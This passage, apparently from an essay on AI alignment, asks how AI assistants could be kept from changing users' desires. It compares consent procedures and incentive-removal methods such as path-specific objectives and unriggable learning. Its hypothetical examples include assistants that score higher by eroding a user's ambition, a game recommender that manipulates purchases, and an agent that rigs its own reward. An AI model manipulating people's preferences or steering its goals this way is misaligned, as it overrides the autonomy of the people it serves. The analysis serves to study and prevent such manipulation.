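Relatives can be wrong too. They may never have known the patient without the illness, or they may dislike how the change has affected the relationship. Adrian's wife, for example, had her own reasons to prefer the old Adrian.

The hardest case is a 62-year-old Dutchman with Parkinson's disease, described by Leentjens and colleagues in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Brain stimulation made him manic, left him with serious debts and took away his ability to make his own decisions. When doctors adjusted it, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's became much worse. Richter recounts that the philosopher Walter Glannon found it paradoxical that the man could freely choose a treatment that would remove his ability to choose whether to continue it.

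Doctors can ask patients what they want both with deep brain stimulation on and with it off. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, recommend that patients reflect on the changes in both states to find out whether they embrace them over time. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, similarly argue that doctors should use the fact that stimulation is reversible to learn what patients more authentically want.

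This is the best answer to the withdrawal problem, but it works only if the change can be switched off. If Mira deletes the assistant, her ambition won't return the way the taste for the Rolling Stones did, so she would have to make the comparison while she still had the desire. She also couldn't rely on an advance instruction to restore it. Richter thinks such instructions might help if a patient falls into an untreatable mania. But if only the patient's personality has changed, Richter considers it far too intrusive to remove the implant against their present wishes, even if they asked for that before the operation. It would surely also be too intrusive to talk a contented Mira back into writing because of a form she once signed.

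### What a workable rule would contain

No existing rule for AI assistants combines these safeguards, so the rule below is a proposal. The last column shows which parts the sources support and which are inference.

| Part of the rule | What it requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Someone with no stake in the answer writes the question and limits how often anyone may ask it | Inference. Scholten and colleagues suggest a neutral party when patients draft directives |
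| What the person learns | The expected change, the method, who gains from it and whether it is likely to last | Ashton and Franklin propose disclosing the expected change. The rest is inference |
| Waiting period | A month passes between a yes and the first step, and a no lasts for a year | Inference, including the lengths |
| Reversible trial | The person tries living as if the desire had gone, before anyone weakens it, and the trial has an end date | Pugh and colleagues and Meier and D'Sa support comparing both states, and Dutch law requires a time limit. Applying this to assistants is inference |
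| Outside review | Someone who knew the person beforehand, and whom the system does not influence, compares her with the starting record | De Haan and colleagues suggest adding relatives' assessments. The record and the independence are inference |

The waiting period exists because people often make these decisions at a low point. *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, a study of brain stimulation for severe depression, notes that patients often choose it in desperation, which can make informed consent difficult. Mira's troubles are milder, but the assistant would probably ask her while she was stuck.

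The outside reviewer matters most when the person whose desire was changed sees nothing wrong. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, which is about brain implants that adjust themselves, 30 percent of the researchers raised concerns about unwanted effects on personality and identity. These effects are particularly hard to handle when patients don't recognise that their mental state is harming them.

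As for the trial, people already try out traits they don't have. Ashton and Franklin mention the psychologist Brian Little, an introvert who behaved like an extravert to teach well, without having to become one first.

Suppose Mira has been stuck on her book for a year, and the assistant expects her to be happier without it. The assistant has to refer the matter to an independent adviser rather than start dropping hints. The adviser tells Mira that the assistant is proposing conversations likely to weaken her wish to write, perhaps permanently. The adviser then asks two separate questions: whether she wants help letting go of the wish, and whether she wants help keeping it. If she says yes to both, she hasn't made up her mind, so the assistant does neither.

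If Mira wants only to let the novel go, she first waits a month. The assistant doesn't bring the subject up, though it still helps with the book if she asks. Then she takes six weeks off writing. The manuscript stays where it is, and her writing hour returns to the calendar on an agreed date unless she removes it. She rereads what she wrote in January and talks to a friend who has heard about the novel for years. The friend can ask for more time but can't forbid the change, because the ambition is Mira's and the friend may just be looking forward to the book launch. If Mira still wants to let the novel go, the assistant may help her do so, openly and for a fixed period.

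The procedure for asking permission should be more thorough the more a desire shapes a person's life and the harder it would be to restore. For someone who wants to like mushrooms, a long procedure would be absurd, and one honest question might be enough.

The rule also covers only the changes that the assistant predicts. If it recommends good television and Mira's ambition fades as a side effect, nobody will have asked her permission, and only the comparison with January's record might reveal the change. The assistant also still scores higher if she says yes, and it can influence her answer beforehand in every conversation except the one the adviser controls.

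## Removing the incentive to change desires

Even with an independent adviser asking the questions, Mira's assistant would score higher if she agreed to give up her novel. The adviser's job would be easier if the assistant had nothing to gain from her answer. Researchers have proposed several objectives that remove this incentive, along with others that penalize changing people or forbid it beyond a limit. Most of these researchers had recommender systems in mind, so the calculations below for Mira and the smoker apply their methods to new cases.

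### Scoring by the original user

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for unwanted incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram. Its nodes represent the system's decision, the system's score and the things in between, and its arrows show what affects what. The system has an instrumental control incentive over something if influencing that thing is a means to a higher score. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive can exist only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the score.

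A recommender rewarded for clicks can gain by changing the user's opinions, because the posts it shows affect her opinions and her opinions affect what she clicks. To remove this incentive, developers can train a separate model to predict what the user would click if she still had her original opinions, and reward the recommender for those predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender still gains by finding posts she would like, but no longer by changing her opinions.

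A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives the example of a recommender that offers a user five posts in turn. She leaves as soon as she declines one. She has a 50 percent chance of clicking a post about cats and a 40 percent chance of clicking one about pandas, but once she has read a panda post she will click every one that follows. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary recommender has an incentive to make her a panda enthusiast. If the recommender instead scores posts by her original opinions, every panda post has a 40 percent chance of a click, so the panda series scores only 0.66 clicks and the recommender shows her cats.

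The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts that users saw individually. The commenter points out that learning from one post per user would leave developers with far less data and might make the recommendations much worse.

An assistant like Mira's raises a further problem because desires also affect what people do, whereas opinions in the recommender's diagram affect only clicks. The assistant of Derek, the would-be poet, therefore had a reason to change his desires even when his original self did all the scoring, since his desires affected his actions and his actions affected the score.

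### Ignoring reward that comes through changed desires

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, also remove the incentive created by that longer path. The designer first decides which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning it is hard to say what we want for them and easy to harm them deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system is then not rewarded for anything it achieves by changing the delicate parts, however indirectly.

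Ordinary objective: the expected value of U(a, Z_a)

Path-specific objective: the expected value of U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward, a is the action being evaluated and ā is a default action. Z_a and Z_ā are the courses the delicate part would take after a and ā, respectively. The system therefore evaluates each action as if it had its usual effects on everything except the person's desires.

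Z_ā describes something that didn't happen, so the designer has to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy that the designer trusts. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a rule for how such desires usually develop, or assume that they stay as they are.

In a simple experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it values the short way as if the person were still blocking it, and goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

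If Mira, for her own reasons, lost interest in writing, an assistant built like this would accept the change. It would avoid lock-in because it bases each new decision on what she wants at that point. For the same reason, it would also accept any loss of interest that it caused by accident.

In the original example, editing Mira's desires scored 9 because it had a 95 percent chance of earning 10 points for ending her conflict. Suppose the designer marks all her desires as delicate and measures the conflict by how far her timetable forces her to choose between them. The path-specific objective calculates the conflict as if she still wanted to write, so editing earns none of the 10 points and scores −0.5 for the effort. Finding her a free hour before work still counts in full, so helping can score up to 5.8. Encouragement earns nothing because it works by strengthening her wish. If she gets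 stuck, doing nothing scores 0, which is better than editing. The designer no longer has to guess how strongly she objects or whether she would notice.

Path-specific objectives work less well for the smoker. Her state goal awarded 6 points for losing the craving. If her craving is delicate, the system is scored as if she still has it, whatever the system does, so it can't earn those 6 points. Without them, smoking scores higher than not smoking, so the system helps her smoke despite her wish to quit. Reweighting still works, because it makes smoking worth less without rewarding any change in her. A designer who wants to use path-specific objectives should therefore include meta-preferences as weights, and set those weights by a process the system can't influence.

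### Influence without an incentive

A system can change people without gaining anything from it. Farquhar and colleagues call something "stable" if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, which they say is hard to prove.

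Their second experiment uses simulated users who, by design, become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations cause more because they show people the same topics more often.

Mira's ambition may be just as unstable. If she asks for something to watch and the assistant finds a series she loves, she may write less and gradually care less about writing. An influence incentive, as defined earlier, is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes changes like this one, which are only side effects of the best policy. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presented an early version of the diagram method, and its 2025 revision adds "impact incentives",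 which cover whatever a system will affect, intentionally or not.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a case where the method removes the incentive in theory but the system still behaves manipulatively. A mobile game sells a longsword and a flashier, more expensive mace that is no better. The system can match a new player against a strong opponent who carries the mace. The player loses, concludes that the mace is better and buys one. To prevent this, the designer scores the system by what the player would have bought with her original opinion of the two weapons.

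But watching the opponent also teaches her how to use a mace. The system never observes a player who has learned this and kept her original opinion, so it can't determine whether the opinion or the knowledge leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the knowledge, which the designer didn't hold fixed, it will predict a sale and keep choosing opponents with maces. One of the method's developers agreed that a system with no incentive to change desires may still influence people as a side effect. Armstrong thought this case was more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

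The same could happen to Mira, since a remark about rejection rates both informs and discourages her. If the designer holds her wish to write fixed but not her knowledge of publishing, the assistant may attribute her quieter evenings to what she has learned and keep making the remarks.

### Penalising distance from a baseline

A penalty can also cover changes that are side effects, because it depends on how much someone's preferences change, not on why. Carroll and colleagues proposed one for recommenders in 2022. They use records of what users saw and chose, along with an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, to train a model that predicts how a new recommender would change users' preferences. A company can then check the recommender before releasing it.

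The objective then adds three ratings of each item the user chooses:

rating by her preferences at the time + ν₁ × rating by her starting preferences + ν₂ × rating by the preferences she would have had under random recommendations

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much each of the two baselines counts. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have compared users with someone who had access to all content and full control over how her preferences developed. No such person exists, so they used random recommendations instead, which at least remove the recommender's steering. The penalty that reduced preference shifts in their simulation also lowered engagement somewhat.

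Suppose both weights are 1, and Mira rates an evening of writing at 6 by all three sets of preferences, for a total of 18. If the assistant edits her desires, she rates an evening of television at 9, but it is worth only 3 by each of the two baselines, for a total of 15. The assistant therefore prefers to help her write. But if it could make her love television enough to rate it at 13, the total would be 19, and the assistant would prefer to edit her desires. A strong enough new desire can thus outweigh the penalty.

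The baseline is also harder to choose for an assistant. A video app's baseline can be random film recommendations, but random replies from a chatbot would show little about how Mira's ambitions would have developed without it. The designer might instead use an assistant that only answers direct questions as the baseline, but then even a welcome suggestion would count as a departure from it.

### Learning that the AI cannot steer

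So far, the designer has known what to reward. An assistant that is still learning what Mira wants could also raise its score by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because it is easier to do well in banking.

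If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. A process is **unriggable** if the learner's actions can't change the goal it expects, on average, to end up with. For example, if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the child's choice of whom to ask doesn't change her odds of ending up with either goal.

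A riggable process can make a learner waste effort. Suppose only the father is at home, and the child loses 2 points by phoning the mother. The child should phone, because she then gets 10 − 2 = 8 points instead of 1. But the call doesn't make the child a better banker or a better doctor, so she loses 2 points by the standards of either career.

Making a process unriggable isn't enough to remove the incentive to change desires. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, the agent is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

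The stricter condition is that the process be **uninfluenceable**, meaning that the correct goal depends only on facts about the world and the learner's actions can only uncover those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the learner's actions and observations affect which world it thinks it is in, but not which goal is correct in that world. For example, if a child knows that her parents agree, asking either one only reveals what both already think. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

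Armstrong and colleagues also present a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as making the goal depend on what the learner would have found if it hadn't acted. For Mira, this could mean using the answers she would have given before the assistant began working with her. Like an early record of her meta-preferences, this would leave the assistant with nothing to gain from wearing down her objection.

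An uninfluenceable learning process prevents the assistant from influencing the goal it learns, but doesn't prevent it from changing the person. Mira's assistant had learned her preferences correctly from the start, and changing her desires still scored higher than helping her. If the process correctly learns that she wants her conflict to end, and the designer treats this as a state goal, the assistant can still end the conflict by changing her.

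### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran published the fullest recent proposal in February 2026. They set limits on how a system may change people and let it pursue people's well-being within those limits. They model the state of the world, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b, which can all change at every step. They also separate the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames options, because designers and institutions control that design. The person's true well-being over the whole course of events can't be observed, so the system maximises an estimate of it.

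Kanwal and Tran's five constraints, which they call "meta-preferences", are inner coherence, reflective endorsement, bounded influence, epistemic integrity and empowerment under uncertainty. They chose these constraints themselves, partly based on psychological research, so the person may not hold these meta-preferences. They say that other choices are possible.

**Inner coherence** limits conflict between layers of preference, such as short-term wants and long-term commitments:

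J_coh = Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how much the layers disagree at time t in situation s, γ can make later conflict count for less, and ε_coh is the maximum total conflict allowed. Suppose Mira's short-term wants would have her write on 10 percent of evenings and her commitments on 90 percent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, puts the disagreement at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant removes the commitment, both layers would have her write on 10 percent of evenings, and the disagreement is 0.

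The constraint can even require editing. If each step is a week and later conflict counts in full, leaving Mira alone for a year gives a total conflict of about 28. A limit of 10 would forbid that. It would allow helping her write only if this settled the conflict by about the nineteenth week, but it would allow an edit that takes ten weeks, since the total would be at most 5.3. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit as the conflict a system may induce, but their formula also counts the conflict Mira already had. Subtracting her baseline conflict would correct this, though editing would still be allowed.

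**Reflective endorsement** limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events, τ, when she looks back on it at the final time T:

J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

The regret is measured by her final preferences, θ_T. An edited Mira who no longer cares about novels has little to regret, so the edit passes. A Mira who kept her ambition but got stuck may regret a lot, so honest help could fail. Kanwal and Tran mention that the judgement could cover a period of time instead. If that period began before the edit, the earlier Mira could object, but the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give her objection.

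**Bounded influence** therefore has to do most of the work. It compares the person's average preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

J_inf = Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Here d measures distance, B is the influence budget for the whole period, and δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change. But Δ(t) is the total gap from the baseline at time t, not the change since the previous step, so δ_max also caps how far the system can ever move someone's average preferences.

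This can stop the assistant from removing a desire entirely. Suppose Mira's wish to write has a strength of 0.6, her wish to watch television has a strength of 0.5, B is 5 and δ_max is 0.2. Removing the wish to write would shift it by 0.6, which exceeds δ_max. But the assistant could reduce it by 0.15, which is enough to make television the stronger desire. If it does this in the twentieth week, Mira could spend the rest of the year watching television, and the total shift would be 4.95, just under B. A limit on distance applies equally to a small change that alters someone's life and one that makes no difference.

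The formula also compares averages, so a policy that is equally likely to end Mira's ambition or turn it into an obsession could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this. The budget also treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so a limit low enough to protect Mira's ambition could prevent the smoker from getting rid of her craving.

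**Epistemic integrity** requires that a system not, on average, worsen the factual errors that someone's preferences depend on. This would stop the assistant from lying about publishers, but not from repeating true rejection rates every week, which might even make her beliefs more accurate.

**Empowerment under uncertainty** requires the system to keep people's options open when their preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict. Mira's preferences conflict, so the assistant would have to avoid narrowing what she might come to want. This approach may suit her case best, but it is the only one of the five for which Kanwal and Tran give no formula.

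They also leave most other details open, including how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, regret and distance, where to set the limits, and which baseline to use. They suggest that minimal intervention might be the right baseline in some settings and a human tutor in others. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's present course involves serious harm, such as addiction. Whether the budget protects anyone depends on these choices. If the baseline were an assistant that already discouraged novelists, talking Mira out of her book would count as no influence.

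### The author who wishes he liked mushrooms

Ashton and Franklin object that the methods of Everitt, Farquhar, Carroll and their colleagues ignore what users think of a change, and write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it." Some people are glad when a recommender changes their tastes. Tracing what might cause the author who wishes he liked mushrooms to start liking them doesn't show that he would welcome the change.

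Suppose he rates a mushroom dish at −2 and his usual pasta at 5, but after ten mushroom dinners he would rate mushroom dishes at 8. A meal planner that uses his original tastes never serves him mushrooms. A path-specific planner doesn't either, because it gets no credit for raising his rating to 8. With a baseline penalty, mushrooms score at most 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 once he likes them, while pasta scores 15. A planner that uses real-time reward would get him to like mushrooms if it looked far enough ahead, but it would do the same to someone who was happy to keep disliking them.

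The objection is right about what these methods reward, but removing an incentive needn't prevent a change that someone has asked for. A path-specific objective gives no credit for gains that come through a change in people's tastes, but it doesn't forbid influencing those tastes. If the author asks for one mushroom dish a week, the designer can reward the system for serving it, whether or not he comes to like it. His taste may then change as he hoped. Similarly, piano teachers who charge by the lesson aren't paid for changing their pupils' tastes, but their pupils often come to love music.

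One drawback is that the planner has no reason to choose the dishes most likely to win him over, so he may need to specify those as well. This limitation could be serious for a smoker who needs skilled help to lose her craving. Rewarding a system for fulfilling requests also gives it a reason to encourage easy ones, so the designer would have to treat the requests themselves as delicate or have someone independent record them.

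Ashton and Franklin are also right that somebody has to find out which changes a person wants. Farquhar and colleagues describe deciding what is delicate as a complicated ethical decision. Their method can remove an assistant's incentive to make Mira lose her ambition, but only Mira can say whether she wants help losing it.

| Method | What goes in | What the designer computes | What it blocks | What gets through |
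|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original-user scoring (Everitt and colleagues) | A model of the user's original preferences | The score she would have given before any influence | Changing her so that she gives higher ratings | Side effects, and changes that pay off through her actions |
| Path-specific objective (Farquhar and colleagues) | A causal model, a list of delicate things and a default action | The reward if her desires had followed their default course | Changing her desires as a means to any reward | Side effects, and influence through anything missing from the list |
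| Baseline penalty (Carroll and colleagues) | Past choices, a model of how preferences change and a baseline | A weighted sum of ratings by her current and baseline preferences | Changes that add less reward than the penalty takes away | Changes that create a strong enough new desire |
| Unriggable learning (Armstrong and colleagues) | Possible goals and the evidence for each | Whether the AI's actions alter the goal it expects on average | Steering the learning towards an easier goal | Tricks that leave the average unchanged, as in the chess example |
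| Uninfluenceable learning (Armstrong and colleagues) | The same, with the goal fixed by facts the AI can't alter | The probability of each goal, given those facts | Changing her answers or objections to alter the goal | Editing her to satisfy a goal it has learned correctly |
| Constructive Alignment (Kanwal and Tran) | Estimated preferences and beliefs, a baseline and several limits | Estimated well-being, subject to five constraints | Large shifts in average preferences, and added factual error | Small but decisive shifts, and opposite shifts that cancel out |
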